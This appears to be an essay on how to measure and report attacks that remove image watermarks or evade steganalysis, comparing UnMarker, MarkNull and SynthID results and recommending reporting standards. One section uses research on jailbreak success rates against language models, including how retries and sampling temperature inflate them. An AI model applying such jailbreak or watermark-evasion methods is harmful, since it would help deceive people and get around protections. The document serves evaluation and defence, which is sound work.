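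If Eve obtains Alice's program, she can make as many examples as she likes by hiding messages in her own photographs. For ADV-EMB, she would also need the detector that Alice targeted, or something close to it. The similarity between images from different rounds suggests that a rough imitation of it might be enough, but every round in that test targeted the same network design and used images from the same collection.

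Without the program, Eve has to collect examples, and the number she needs depends on how subtle the method is. Chaumont estimates that training SRNet, a leading steganalysis network, takes more than 15,000 pairs of cover and stego images. Retraining it for a particular method can take far fewer. *StegGNN* (2026), which presents a new neural-network method for hiding data, reports that SRNet needed at least 100 image pairs from that method to exceed 95% accuracy, and describes this as a challenge for real-world detection.

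Anybody with a copy of the program could produce a hundred pairs very quickly, but an investigator who has intercepted a few suspicious pictures and doesn't have the originals would find it much harder to get them. An accuracy of 95% allows an FPR of up to 10%, so Eve might well need many more examples to reach an FPR low enough to use on a real channel.

Alice usually can't tell whether Eve has retrained her detector. *CNN-based Steganalysis and Parametric Adversarial Embedding* (2019) points out that a sender who doesn't know what kind of stego images the detector was trained on may not want to fool the original detector as thoroughly as possible. The results for fixed shares of steering show why. Steering half of the coefficients is very effective against an old detector but useless against a retrained one, while a lighter adjustment gives Alice some protection against both.

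The min-max approach makes the order of moves less important, because Alice has already faced retrained detectors before she sends the picture. Every round means training another neural network, so some senders won't take the time. *Stego Battlefield* (2026), a recent evaluation of hiding methods and detectors, assumes a sender who prefers less demanding methods when they work about as well, and explicitly leaves out a fully adaptive sender with white-box access to the detector. Its results therefore describe senders who use existing tools, and would probably overstate Eve's success if Alice had prepared for Eve's detector.

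Once Alice has sent a picture, she can't change it, but Eve can keep a copy and examine it again with next year's detector. An evasion rate measured on the day of sending is enough if the message only has to stay hidden for a week. If discovery in five years would still harm Alice, the picture also has to evade detectors that haven't been trained yet.

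## Why do studies of the same attack report different rates?

Studies of UnMarker, an attack that removes watermarks without consulting any detector, report very different results. Its inventors found that no watermark they tested stayed detectable in more than 43% of images. A second team removed the watermark from all 186 images it tried, while a third found that UnMarker left about 92% of the hidden bits readable. The teams measured different things and seem to have run the attack with different settings. Chance matters for some of the smaller gaps but can't explain the large ones.

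### One name for several attacks

Kassis and Hengartner presented the attack in *UnMarker* (2024). They argue that a watermark that survives ordinary editing must sit in the image's frequencies, meaning how quickly brightness changes from pixel to pixel across the whole picture. They expect most watermarks to sit in the fine detail, but StegaStamp and Tree-Ring, which can alter what the picture shows, to sit in the gradual changes. The full attack therefore crops the picture by 10% and disturbs both the fine detail and the gradual changes.

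They tested seven watermarks on 100 images each. Three of these (Yu1, Yu2 and PTW) mark the output of an older kind of image generator. The table shows how often the detector still found the watermark, at a false positive rate of 2% for Tree-Ring and at most 1% for the others.

| Watermark | Crop alone | Both disturbances, no crop | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu1 | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| Yu2 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
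| HiDDeN | 100% | 66% | 0% |
| PTW | 100% | 6% | 11% |
| Stable Signature | 100% | 9% | 4% |
| StegaStamp | 100% | 59% | 43% |
| Tree-Ring | 100% | 98% | 40% |

The 43% ceiling holds only for the full attack. Without the crop, five of the seven watermarks stayed detectable in more than half of the images, even though the crop alone defeated only Yu2. Kassis and Hengartner think the crop cuts off the part of the watermark near the edges, leaving less for the other two steps to erase. They also say a stronger disturbance removes Tree-Ring without a crop, though it may leave visible flaws. The name "UnMarker" therefore covers several attacks of very different strength.

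*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) repeated the Tree-Ring test with 100 prompts and also found that the crop had a large effect. When UnMarker disturbed only the gradual changes and didn't crop, 95.6% of images stayed detectable. With a 10% crop, detection fell to 18%. The crop also changed which attack was more effective. OpenAI's GPT-4o, used as an image editor, removed the watermark better than UnMarker did without the crop, but with the crop UnMarker did better, leaving 18% of images detectable compared with 56% for GPT-4o.

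The 18% is well below the 40% in the original study. With 100 images in each test, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times, so something else probably differed, possibly the threshold. Tree-Ring's detector measures how far the pattern it recovers is from the expected one, and in the original study it flagged an image if the distance was 71 or less. After the full attack, the distance was typically about 71.4. With so many images close to the threshold, a slight change would have reclassified a lot of them. Such thresholds are also easy to get slightly wrong, because an FPR of 2% on 100 unmarked images depends on just two of them.

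Kassis and Hengartner count a watermark as defeated once detection falls below 50%, because a coin toss would flag half of all fakes. This rule treats StegaStamp at 43% and HiDDeN at 0% as equally defeated. But a coin toss also flags half of all genuine images. If half of the suspicious images are fake, as they assume, the coin is right 50% of the time, and the images it flags are no more likely to be fake than the rest. A detector that flags 43% of fakes and 1% of genuine images is right 71% of the time, and 43 of every 44 flags are correct. Kassis and Hengartner reply that only the fakes matter for security. This is reasonable for measuring how many fakes get through, but a journalist who sees a flag would have good reason to trust it.

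### Readable bits and detected images

Cao and colleagues compared UnMarker with their own attack, MarkNull, on 100 images for each of nine watermarks. For the eight watermarks that carry a message, they report bit accuracy, the share of message bits that the decoder reads correctly. Guessing gives 50%. After UnMarker, the average was 91.81%, higher than after any other dedicated removal attack in the test and about the same as after adding random noise (90.48%).

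Bit accuracy isn't a detection rate. The detector flags an image if enough bits match the expected message. In an unmarked image each bit has an even chance of matching, so for a message of k bits and a detector that requires more than τ matches,

FPR = (1 ÷ 2ᵏ) × the sum of C(k, i) for i from τ + 1 to k

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of k. For an FPR of 1%, the threshold is about 69% of the bits in a 48-bit message but only 62% in a 96-bit one, because chance matches stay closer to half when there are more bits. An attack can therefore lower bit accuracy from 100% to 75% without a single image evading detection, while a further drop to 60% lets them all through.

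The sharpest disagreement is over the pseudorandom-code (PRC) watermark. Goonatilake and Ateniese found that UnMarker removed it from 186 of 186 images, whereas Cao and colleagues found an average bit accuracy of 91.47%. The two results use different measures, so they might both be right. Cao and colleagues put the detection threshold for PRC at 60%. If a share r of the images evaded detection, each of those had a bit accuracy of at most 60%, and the others had at most 100%. So

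average bit accuracy ≤ 60% × r + 100% × (1 − r)

An average of 91.47% means that r is at most 21.3%. At most 21 of the 100 images can therefore have evaded a detector with that threshold, compared with every image in the other study.

A much stricter detector is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the two results. A detector that required every bit to be correct would reject an image with 91% of them correct, but the two teams also ran three other attacks on PRC, and those results are evidence against a much stricter detector. In the table, the counts are from Goonatilake and Ateniese, and the bit accuracies are from Cao and colleagues.

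| Attack on PRC | Watermark removed | Average bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NFPA | 168 of 168 images | 49.41% |
| CtrlRegen+ | 334 of 500 images | 52.18% |
| Diffusion regeneration | 2 of 186 images | 96.76% |
| UnMarker | 186 of 186 images | 91.47% |

The two studies agree closely on NFPA and diffusion regeneration, and roughly on CtrlRegen+, though it seems to have worked better for Cao and colleagues. They differ widely only on UnMarker. A detector strict enough to reject every image at around 91% should also have rejected many at around 97%, but it rejected only two. It is more likely that the two teams ran UnMarker differently.

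The images probably explain little of the difference, since both teams took their prompts from the same public collection and used 512 by 512 pixel images. UnMarker's crop could explain the PRC results, because Francati and colleagues found that a single crop and resize erases this watermark. If Goonatilake and Ateniese included the crop and Cao and colleagues left it out, both results would be correct. The 186 removals would then be almost no evidence about the rest of the attack.

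However, the crop can't explain the results for Stable Signature. In the original study, UnMarker cut this watermark's bit accuracy to 52.82% with the crop and 54.59% without it, but Cao and colleagues report 93.41%. The closest result in the original study is 97.6%, when UnMarker cropped the picture and disturbed only the gradual changes. The part of the attack that disturbs fine detail may therefore have been missing or too weak in the later test. The running times don't fit this guess, because leaving out part of the attack should have made it faster. UnMarker took over 700 seconds per image for Cao and colleagues but at most 300 seconds in the original study, both on Nvidia A100 processors.

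For Tree-Ring, Cao and colleagues found that 46% of images stayed detectable, close to the original 40% with the crop and far from the 98% without it. This suggests that they did crop the images, contrary to the explanation for PRC. But Tree-Ring was also easier to remove with other attacks in their tests. Diffusion regeneration without a crop left 78% detectable, compared with 99% in the original study, so a weaker watermark or a stricter threshold could instead explain the 46%. Both teams have published their code, and running the two versions on the same images would probably show which explanation is right.

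So far, more evidence supports the original account of UnMarker as a strong attack. *The watermark that wasn't there*, an article from the university MBZUAI about an attack called RAVEN, describes tests on 15 watermarks, including Tree-Ring, Stable Signature and StegaStamp. UnMarker came closest to matching RAVEN at suppressing detection. Even in Cao and colleagues' small SynthID test, UnMarker succeeded every time.

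### When two rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when a difference between two attack success rates is meaningful. They write about jailbreaks (attempts to get an AI system to comply with harmful requests) but say their argument applies to attack success rates more widely.

They compare an attack test to a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the old one. These rates matter to doctors because they estimate how future patients would fare. Similarly, an attack success rate estimates how often an attack would succeed across all the cases the test is supposed to represent.

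Chouldechova and colleagues say that two rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that comparing the underlying quantities makes sense. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had. In an attack study, the underlying quantity depends on what counts as success, which requests the attacker might make, what the attacker knows and can do, and how the results of individual attempts are combined into one rate.

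The second condition is measurement validity, meaning that each rate accurately measures the quantity it stands for. A precise definition doesn't guarantee this. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a response as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus", a rule that anyone could apply without error but that has nothing to do with safety.

In their main example of a failed comparison, one study makes a single attempt at each request, while another makes many and keeps the response that looks most successful. The second study will usually report a higher rate even if the attacks are equally good. The rate also depends on who chooses the response. If the final judge chooses, one success among the attempts is enough. If the attacker uses a separate scoring program, it may pick a failure even when another attempt succeeded.

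The two headline figures for UnMarker do not meet the first condition, because 43% is a share of images and 91.81% is a share of bits. Converting the share of bits into a limit on the evasion rate, as above for PRC, makes the figures comparable only if the attacks had the same settings.

Ranking attacks by average bit accuracy also has a validity problem. When bit accuracy is well below 50%, most of the bits have flipped, and a defender who notices can flip them back, so the attack hasn't removed more of the watermark than one that leaves accuracy at 50%. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this, but their average still counts the lower accuracy as a better result. MarkNull's average of 53.14% includes two watermarks at about 42%, which offset others on which more than 60% of the bits survived.

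Averaging each result's distance from 50% avoids this problem. MarkNull still comes first, at 7.3 percentage points, but NFPA moves from fourth place to second, at 8.1 points. MarkNull-A, the faster version of MarkNull, drops from second to third, at 11.2 points. NFPA still does far more visible damage than MarkNull or MarkNull-A. Even this corrected average isn't an evasion rate. For the watermark VINE, MarkNull left an average bit accuracy of 64.93%, above the detection threshold of 62%, so the detector must still have found some marks.

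Applied strictly, the two conditions would rule out most comparisons between published studies of evasion. This seems right for claims that one attack is better than another, but rates that fail the conditions can still be informative. Although the results for PRC don't show how good UnMarker is, they show that the two teams must have differed in at least one of the attack they ran, the kind of images they used, and the rule they judged it by.

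### How much chance can explain

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that could reasonably have produced an observed count. For 20 successes in 20 tries, the lowest rate in a two-sided 95% interval is the one that would produce such a perfect score only 2.5% of the time:

p²⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.83

The interval therefore runs from about 83% to 100%. A two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while a one-sided limit puts the whole 5% at one end, which makes that limit slightly tighter. Goonatilake and Ateniese's limit of 1.98% for no successes in 150 tries is one-sided; the two-sided limit would be 2.43%. The difference is small here, but readers who compare limits from different studies need to know which kind each one is.

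All 186 removal attempts succeeded, which puts the one-sided lower limit on the removal rate at 98.4%. Chance therefore can't explain the gap between this result and an evasion rate of at most 21%.

Results nearer the middle are much less certain. For 43 detections in 100 images, the 95% interval runs from about 33% to 53%. This includes 50%, so by Kassis and Hengartner's rule, the finding that UnMarker defeats StegaStamp could be due to chance. For Tree-Ring, at 40 detections in 100, the interval runs from about 30% to just over 50%. Cao and colleagues' figure of 46% for Tree-Ring is well within this range, so it doesn't conflict with the original result. Narrowing an interval from about ten points either side to five takes roughly four times as many images.

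These intervals only account for chance in which images the researchers used. They don't account for a missing crop, a different threshold or an unsuitable measure, and Chouldechova and colleagues stress that adding more images doesn't fix those problems. The intervals are also valid only if the results are independent, and the verdicts from Google's chatbot in the SynthID test may not have been.

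### Many tries at the same item

Suppose an attack evades the detector 5% of the time. If every try at an item has the same independent chance, 20 tries raise the rate to

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

But a rate of 5% can also mean that one item in twenty always evades the detector and the other nineteen never do. Repeating the attack then leaves the rate at 5%. If item i has a chance pᵢ of success on each try, the share of items with at least one success in k tries is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all items.

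| Chance of success on each try | Success in one try | Success in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for every item | 5% | 64% |
| 10% for half of the items, zero for the rest | 5% | 44% |
| 100% for one item in 20, zero for the rest | 5% | 5% |

Real attacks can fall between the extremes. In Huang and colleagues' test, 20 rewrites of each watermarked text raised the evasion rate from 32% to 89%. The rate would have been above 99.9% if every text had had the same independent 32% chance of evading detection on each try.

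Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect in language models, using 100 harmful requests. They varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's responses are. The average success rate for a single attempt hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual requests became much more varied.

At a very low temperature, the model gives almost the same response every time, so a request tends either always to succeed or always to fail. At higher temperatures, more requests succeed some of the time, so an attacker gains more by retrying. Two systems with the same single-try rate can therefore differ greatly in how well they withstand a persistent attacker. Researchers can measure this difference by attacking each item several times, but not by testing more items once each.

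### Choosing the best setting after the test

Most attacks have adjustable settings, such as how strongly they alter the image. If researchers try many settings on the same test images and report the best result, the rate will be too high, because the best setting probably did well on those images partly by chance.

Suppose an attack has 20 possible settings, all with a true evasion rate of 50%, and a researcher tests each setting on the same 20 images. A setting will succeed on 10 images on average, but some will do better or worse by chance. The best of the 20 settings will typically succeed on about 14 images, so the researcher would report an evasion rate of 70%. If the researcher then tests that setting on 20 new images, it will succeed on 10 on average, because the researcher didn't use those images to choose the setting.

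The inflation is smaller with larger test sets:

| Test images | Expected rate for the best of 20 settings | Expected rate on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 71% | 50% |
| 100 | 59% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 50% |

These figures assume that the settings succeed or fail independently. In practice, similar settings tend to succeed on the same images, which makes the inflation smaller. Some settings may also really be better than others, in which case choosing the best one is sensible. Its results on the new images then show how much of its lead was real.

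Tuning can also make a comparison between attacks unfair. Cao and colleagues tried five different numbers of steps and six learning rates for MarkNull, but ran the rival attacks with the settings from their original papers. The trends they found were fairly clear, so luck in choosing the settings probably added little to MarkNull's results. The larger concern is that the rival attacks weren't tuned to these images and watermarks. Published settings are a reasonable choice, and Cao and colleagues say they make the comparison fair because they give images of comparable visual quality. Even so, a gap between a tuned attack and an untuned one partly reflects the tuning.

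A separate test set works only if researchers don't use it until the end. If they look at the result, change a setting and test again, the test images become part of the tuning, as happened with the leaderboard in the NeurIPS contest. Goonatilake and Ateniese avoided this in their 750-image test, because none of the images or their originals had been used to train the forensic detectors or set the thresholds.

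An attacker who can query the real detector can legitimately choose the best setting for each image. If the example attack's results are independent across settings, nearly every image will evade detection with at least one of the 20 settings. An attacker without this access has to pick one setting in advance and should still expect a 50% evasion rate.

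## How should an evasion result be reported?

An evasion rate is only useful when reported with the count behind it, the test conditions and the conditions that nobody tested. The hardest condition to choose is the attacker. Some researchers want evaluators to assume the strongest attacker they can think of, while others prefer one who resembles real attackers. A study can report both, since the first test shows how badly a detector can fail and the second helps predict how often it will fail in use.

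### The case for the strongest attacker

Much of this case comes from research on adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Researchers proposed many defences, tested them with existing attacks and reported that they held. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) cites more than a dozen papers that later found such evaluations wrong or incomplete.

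One common cause was gradient masking. Most strong attacks repeatedly calculate which small change to an input would push the model fastest towards a wrong answer. A defence can spoil that calculation without removing the model's weak spots, for example by rounding the input first. The standard attack then fails, but an attacker who knows about the rounding can estimate the right change in another way. Carlini and colleagues therefore think tests with unmodified attacks have very little value. They want evaluators to imagine an "infinitely thorough" attacker who designs the best possible attack on the defence being tested.

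*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how researchers got past all thirteen published defences they tested, even though the designers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers. The researchers read each defence's paper for possible weaknesses, designed an attack to exploit them and revised it after each attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues for the same approach to testing defences for large language models.

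A strong attacker can also find rare failures. If a detector fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but a deliberate search may find one quickly.

An evaluation can assume a strong attacker and still let the defender keep some secrets. Carlini and colleagues allow a secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A cryptographic key usually meets both conditions. A private neural-network watermark detector may meet neither, because replacing it can require retraining and an attacker can use its outputs to train a substitute.

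### The case for a realistic attacker

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that the attackers in research papers have little in common with those whom companies face. They looked through webpages that a security company's phishing detector had been unsure about in July 2022, and had to check 4,600 to find 100 that looked like deliberate attempts at evasion. The attackers had mostly used simple tricks, such as restyling the impersonated company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) or cropping it (20). The researchers found no sign that anybody had calculated gradients, though they acknowledge that they couldn't prove how any page was made.

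The sample is a poor basis for estimating how common sophisticated attacks are. It contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have missed any attack that made the detector confidently classify a phishing page as legitimate.

Apruzzese and colleagues also point out that a detector is usually one part of a larger system. A spammer on Facebook has to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake accounts and unusual activity before a classifier judges the content of a post. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible. An attack that fools the classifier 95% of the time might therefore get very little spam through, particularly if it relies on sending thousands of test posts.

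Later work supports parts of this argument. In *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, Wu et al. (2025) note that studies have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. When Wu et al. attacked commercial cloud services directly, they found the attacks less effective than the published rates imply. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 practitioners and found that all six kinds of attack it asked about apply in practice, but that studies often assume access that attackers rarely have. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection systems, which outsiders normally can't query.

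*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), by Arp, Quiring and colleagues, partly supports each side. The ten common pitfalls it lists include testing only in the laboratory and failing to consider an attacker who targets the learning system itself.

The evidence about phishing applies only partly to watermarks. To calculate gradients, a phisher would need access to somebody else's private detector. MarkNull, the watermark remover from the 20-image SynthID test, needs only a public diffusion model, and Cao and colleagues have published its code and a trained network for its faster version. Attackers who prefer simple tricks may well use a sophisticated attack once they can download it for free.

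### A bound and a forecast

An evasion rate measured with a strong attacker is a lower bound on the worst-case rate. If an attack evades a detector 40% of the time, the best possible attack under the same conditions must do at least as well, and may do much better. Only a mathematical proof can give an upper bound, so a detector that withstands the strongest attack in a study may still fail against a stronger one.

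A forecast also requires knowing what real attackers do. If a share w₁ of them use a method with evasion rate r₁, a share w₂ use a method with rate r₂, and so on, then

forecast evasion rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Suppose 90% of the people who try to remove a watermark only crop the picture, which works 1% of the time. Another 9% run a free tool that works 40% of the time, and the last 1% use an expert method that always works. The forecast, averaged over everyone who tries, is 5.5%, while the bound, set by the expert method, is 100%. If somebody then turns the expert method into a free tool and the 9% switch to it, the forecast rises to 10.9%, although the detector hasn't changed. An operator who had seen only the original forecast would have had no warning of this increase.

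Nobody has good figures for these shares, so most studies can't offer a true forecast. They can still report the rate for a realistic kind of attacker and explain why they think it is realistic. Gowal and colleagues note that the relevant attackers depend on how a company deploys its watermark.

Which rate matters more depends on the decision. A newspaper checking whether a missing watermark proves a picture genuine needs the bound, because one skilled forger is enough to mislead it. A platform estimating how many AI-generated pictures its labels will miss needs the forecast, as does a company deciding whether a stronger defence is worth its cost. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that many attacks are either too unlikely to justify making the model itself robust or better handled in other ways.

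The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may reasonably study attackers with perfect knowledge, and Carlini and colleagues say that a study's purpose should determine its method. In slides for a talk, Carlini (2021) also urged researchers to attack real systems under assumptions that hold in practice.

Diaa and colleagues show that both kinds of result fit in one abstract. Theirs gives the success rates against k-SwordStamp without the detector (10.8%) and with the detector and key (39.7%), so a reader can see at once how much the attacker's access matters. Neither rate is a forecast of how often evasion will happen in practice, since nobody knows how many real users would run such attacks.

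### What to state about the attacker

Carlini and colleagues provide a long checklist for testing defences, which covers many of the points below. They warn against following it mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning defines terms and classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but it doesn't provide a format for reporting evasion rates.

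A report should describe the attacker's access in words, because labels such as "black-box" mean different things in different studies. Apruzzese and colleagues found one paper whose black-box attacker had no substitute data and another whose black-box attacker already had trained models for the same task. A third paper used "grey-box" for an attacker with "full knowledge" of everything except the training data, while a fourth called almost the same access white-box. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping the labels and stating what the attacker knows about each component and can do with it. For a watermark, the components are the encoder, the detector, the key and the generator. The report should also say what the detector returns, since a score can help an attacker far more than a yes or no.

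Reports should state the attack's budget with the same care. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) complain in *AttackBench* that researchers present new attacks as better than old ones after running the two with different settings and numbers of calls to the target model. These comparisons can be too optimistic and can unfairly favour one attack.

Limits on computation and limits on queries also differ in how realistic they are. Carlini and colleagues can think of few realistic attackers who could run 100 steps of an attack on their own computer but not 1,000. They suggest doubling the number of steps to check that the success rate doesn't rise. If it does, the attack needed more steps and the reported rate is too low. A limit on queries to somebody else's detector can be realistic, but the report should still show how the rate changes as the limit rises.

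The number of queries is a poor measure of the total effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 contest in which entrants altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors. Four teams evaded all seven detectors with all ten pages.

| Place | Queries | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people, who finished on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Not described |
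| 3rd | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human work |

The winners used the fewest queries, but their method required expert knowledge of how webpages work. The fourth-placed team may have worked the fewest hours. The winners spent less than the 42 days working, because they deliberately waited to see how others were doing. A report should therefore give queries, computing time, money and working hours separately, and say how much expertise the attack requires. It should also distinguish developing an attack from running it, since an expert might take a month to develop an attack that a beginner can run in five minutes.

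### What to state about the detector

A report should identify the detector by its version if the company publishes one, and otherwise by the date of each test, the interface and any settings. The product's name isn't enough, because the product can change. Google's detector changed in October 2026, and the chatbot that reported its results had received a separate fix in July. Cao and colleagues describe using Gemini in fast mode, but their ethics statement says they stayed within the limits of the SynthID "API", a term that usually means an interface for programs. They may have meant the same thing, but if they didn't, other researchers wouldn't know which one to use when repeating the test.

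The report should state both the target false positive rate (FPR) and the rate that the researchers measured on the test items, as Goonatilake and Ateniese did. The two can differ, partly because detectors set their thresholds in different ways. Among the watermarks that Diaa and colleagues compared, PMark sets its threshold with a formula, while SAMark uses a sample of human writing. A formula can mispredict the FPR on real text, and a threshold set on news articles may produce a different FPR on essays.

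Researchers who can't see the threshold can still test the detector on unmarked items. If it flags none of 300, they can say with 95% confidence that the true FPR is no higher than about 1%. Supporting a claim of 0.1% takes about 3,000 unmarked items with no false alarms. If a service doesn't allow that many checks, researchers should report the FPR as unknown.

A report should also say whether the defender could respond to the attack and, if possible, give evasion rates before and after retraining the detector, as Goonatilake and Ateniese did. Cao and colleagues did part of this by building a detector for their own attack. It uses a diffusion model to reconstruct a suspicious image, then measures how much the reconstruction differs from that image. The difference is usually larger for attacked images than for untouched watermarked ones. The detector caught over 90% of attacked images for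 one research watermark, SleeperMark, but the scores for attacked and untouched images overlapped, especially with the faster version of the attack.

### What to state about success

The reader needs to know where the content came from, how the researchers selected it and how often the detector recognised it before the attack. Without the last figure, an item the detector would have missed anyway can count as a successful evasion.

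The report should count an evasion as a success only when the damage stays within a stated limit, or show how the success rate changes with that limit. Carlini and colleagues ask for a curve of success rate against the size of the change, partly to check the attack, since a larger allowance should never make it less successful. With no limit, any attack should succeed almost 100% of the time, because the attacker could replace the picture with a different one. The report should then give the typical amount of damage instead of the success rate. Diaa and colleagues provide the equivalent of the curve for text by reporting success at a range of limits on lost content.

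If success has several conditions, the report should give the joint success rate as well as the separate ones.

The report must also say how many times the attacker tried each item and how the researchers combined the results. Combining different attacks raises a similar problem. Suppose attack A evades the detector on 40 of 100 images and attack B on 35, and both succeed on the same 10. Together they succeed on 65. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting this combined rate:

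combined evasion rate = average over items of [ max over attacks of E(item, attack) ]

E is 1 if that attack evades the detector on that item and 0 if it doesn't. The 65% describes an attacker who can check the results and keep whichever version works. An attacker who can't check them has to use the same attack on every image and would succeed at most 40% of the time. A report that gives only the average of the two attacks, 37.5%, describes neither attacker.

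Percentages should appear with raw counts, such as 96 of 150, a confidence interval, and the method used to calculate the interval. Figures from other studies should be labelled as such. Goonatilake and Ateniese couldn't run the remover Boundary Leakage themselves, so they list its removal rate as 31% in their table and note that the figure comes from its inventors, who used their own watermark and key.

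The researchers should list every important setting and explain how they chose it, including whether they used the test items to do so.

Failed attacks belong in the report too. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that failures by weaker attackers are useful in practice, because these attackers are more common. However, a failed attack may only mean that the researchers made a mistake. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying any new attack on a system known to be weak. They also suggest checking that an attack with full access beats one without it. If the attack with less access does better, the one with full access probably isn't working properly.

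Researchers can also report a failure without knowing its cause. When Goonatilake and Ateniese's search for a stealthier remover failed on all 30 images, they wrote that the search might never have produced a suitable image, might have ranked a good one too low, or might have needed more time. They say the test can't show which explanation is right. Listing these possibilities is more useful to the next researcher than stating that stealthy removal is impossible.

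### Rewriting a claim of 100%

Cao and colleagues write in their conclusion that their attacks "successfully compromise Google's SynthID-Image (100% ASR)". The abstract makes a similar claim without the percentage or the number of images. A reader could easily conclude that the attack will always remove the watermark from any Google image. The following version is more accurate:

In a test published in August 2026, Gemini in fast mode reported no SynthID watermark in any of 20 Imagen 3 images after the MarkNull attack (20 of 20; 95% confidence interval 83% to 100%). The researchers gave no date for the test, set no minimum image quality and reported no results for the same images before the attack.

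The new version says that Gemini "reported no watermark" because the researchers saw only the chatbot's answers. It names the image generator because images from a different generator might give a different result. It uses the publication date because the test date is missing, but the researchers could easily replace it with the test date. They could also add that six attacks by other people did equally well in the same test, so that readers don't think MarkNull found a unique weakness.

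The table below, filled in for this test, is a template for reporting details that don't fit in a sentence. The first column of results gives the designed conditions, the second gives conditions that a real attacker would plausibly face, and the third lists what remains unknown.

| Item | Designed conditions | Realistic conditions | Untested conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and budget | No detector; a public diffusion model; 50 steps per image | The same, plus a limited number of daily checks on Google's website | Whether those checks would help |
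| Cost | 5 to 10 seconds per image on a data-centre processor | A rented or home graphics processor | Time to install and learn the tool |
| Detector and date | SynthID through Gemini in fast mode; no test date given | The current detector website | The detector since its October 2026 update |
| Threshold and FPR | Google's threshold, which is private | The same | How often Gemini would flag unmarked images |
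| Defender's response | None | Google can update its detector | The attack after such an update |
| Content | 20 Imagen 3 images made from public prompts | Fabricated news pictures, often compressed by a platform | Other generators, edited photographs and logos |
| Success rule | Gemini reports no watermark | People accept the picture as genuine | Removal, quality and forensic stealth together |
| Tries per image | One attacked version; number of checks not stated | As many as the attacker likes | Repeated attempts |
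| Choice of settings | Defaults tested on research watermarks, plus a milder version | The published defaults | Settings tuned for SynthID |
| Failed attacks | Autoencoder, 0 of 20 | Cropping, screenshots and other simple edits | Simple edits to the same 20 images |
| Result | 20 of 20 (83% to 100%) | No estimate | No estimate |

The entry in the second column of the last row matters most to anyone who wants to use the result outside the laboratory. Without it, readers may use the 100% instead. A study that tested a realistic attacker can report a second count and interval there.

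The table also works for hidden messages, where "access" covers what Alice knows about Eve's detector and "content" covers the cameras and software used to produce the training and test photographs. The success rule should include whether Bob could still read the message.

### Abstracts and press releases

An abstract has room for the main conditions. Goonatilake and Ateniese report their count (one success in 750) and all three of its conditions in one sentence. An abstract for the SynthID test could say that MarkNull evaded SynthID, according to Gemini, on 20 of 20 images (95% interval 83% to 100%). This is only slightly longer than the original claim.

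Press releases are more likely to omit the conditions of a result. The University of Waterloo announced UnMarker under the headline *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, but the text gave a success rate of more than 50%. A watermark that an attacker removes half the time still identifies the other half of the attacked pictures, along with many more that nobody has attacked.

A report should claim only what its evidence supports. One verified success is enough to show that someone can remove a watermark, and therefore that a missing watermark doesn't prove a picture genuine. A claim about how often removal works requires a sample of images like those that matter to the reader. A claim that one attack is better than another requires testing both under the same conditions. If Gemini's reports were correct, the SynthID test supports the claim that removal is possible quite well. It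 gives only rough support for a success rate and, because eight attacks tied, very little for a ranking of attacks.

"Breaks", "defeats" and "universal" suggest a success rate near 100% under any conditions, so writers should avoid them unless the evidence is that strong. A company also shouldn't call its detector "robust" without saying which edits or attacks it tested, and it shouldn't describe an average as the "worst case". If a study tested only ordinary edits, its press release should say that nobody had tried to remove the watermark.

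### What to publish and what to withhold

A report should give other researchers enough detail to check the result. Carlini and colleagues recommend releasing the code and trained models. In one earlier project, researchers spent five times as long rebuilding other people's defences as testing them. Apruzzese and colleagues found that researchers had released the code for only 51% of the 88 security papers in their survey. They suspect that some researchers fear criticism, and they recommend treating mistakes as something to learn from.

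Publishing an attack on a watermark in public use also helps people who want to misuse it. As a compromise, Goonatilake and Ateniese released image lists, trained detectors, scores for each image and the results of the watermark checks, but kept the watermark keys secret. Others can recalculate the published rates, though they can't repeat the watermark checks.

Cao and colleagues released more, including MarkNull's code, trained network and instructions. They write that they "will disclose" their findings to Google, so it is unclear whether Google heard before the public did. The extra risk may have been modest, because an older public attack had the same success rate in their test. But they couldn't have known how much Google could do with advance notice.

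It is safer to tell the company first and agree on a publication date. Security researchers often allow about 90 days. A company whose watermark was evaded can use that time to update its detector, change the marks on new images or warn people who rely on the results. Waiting longer may not help much with images already in circulation. The company shouldn't be able to block publication, and the final report should include its response and whether it changed the detector after the test.

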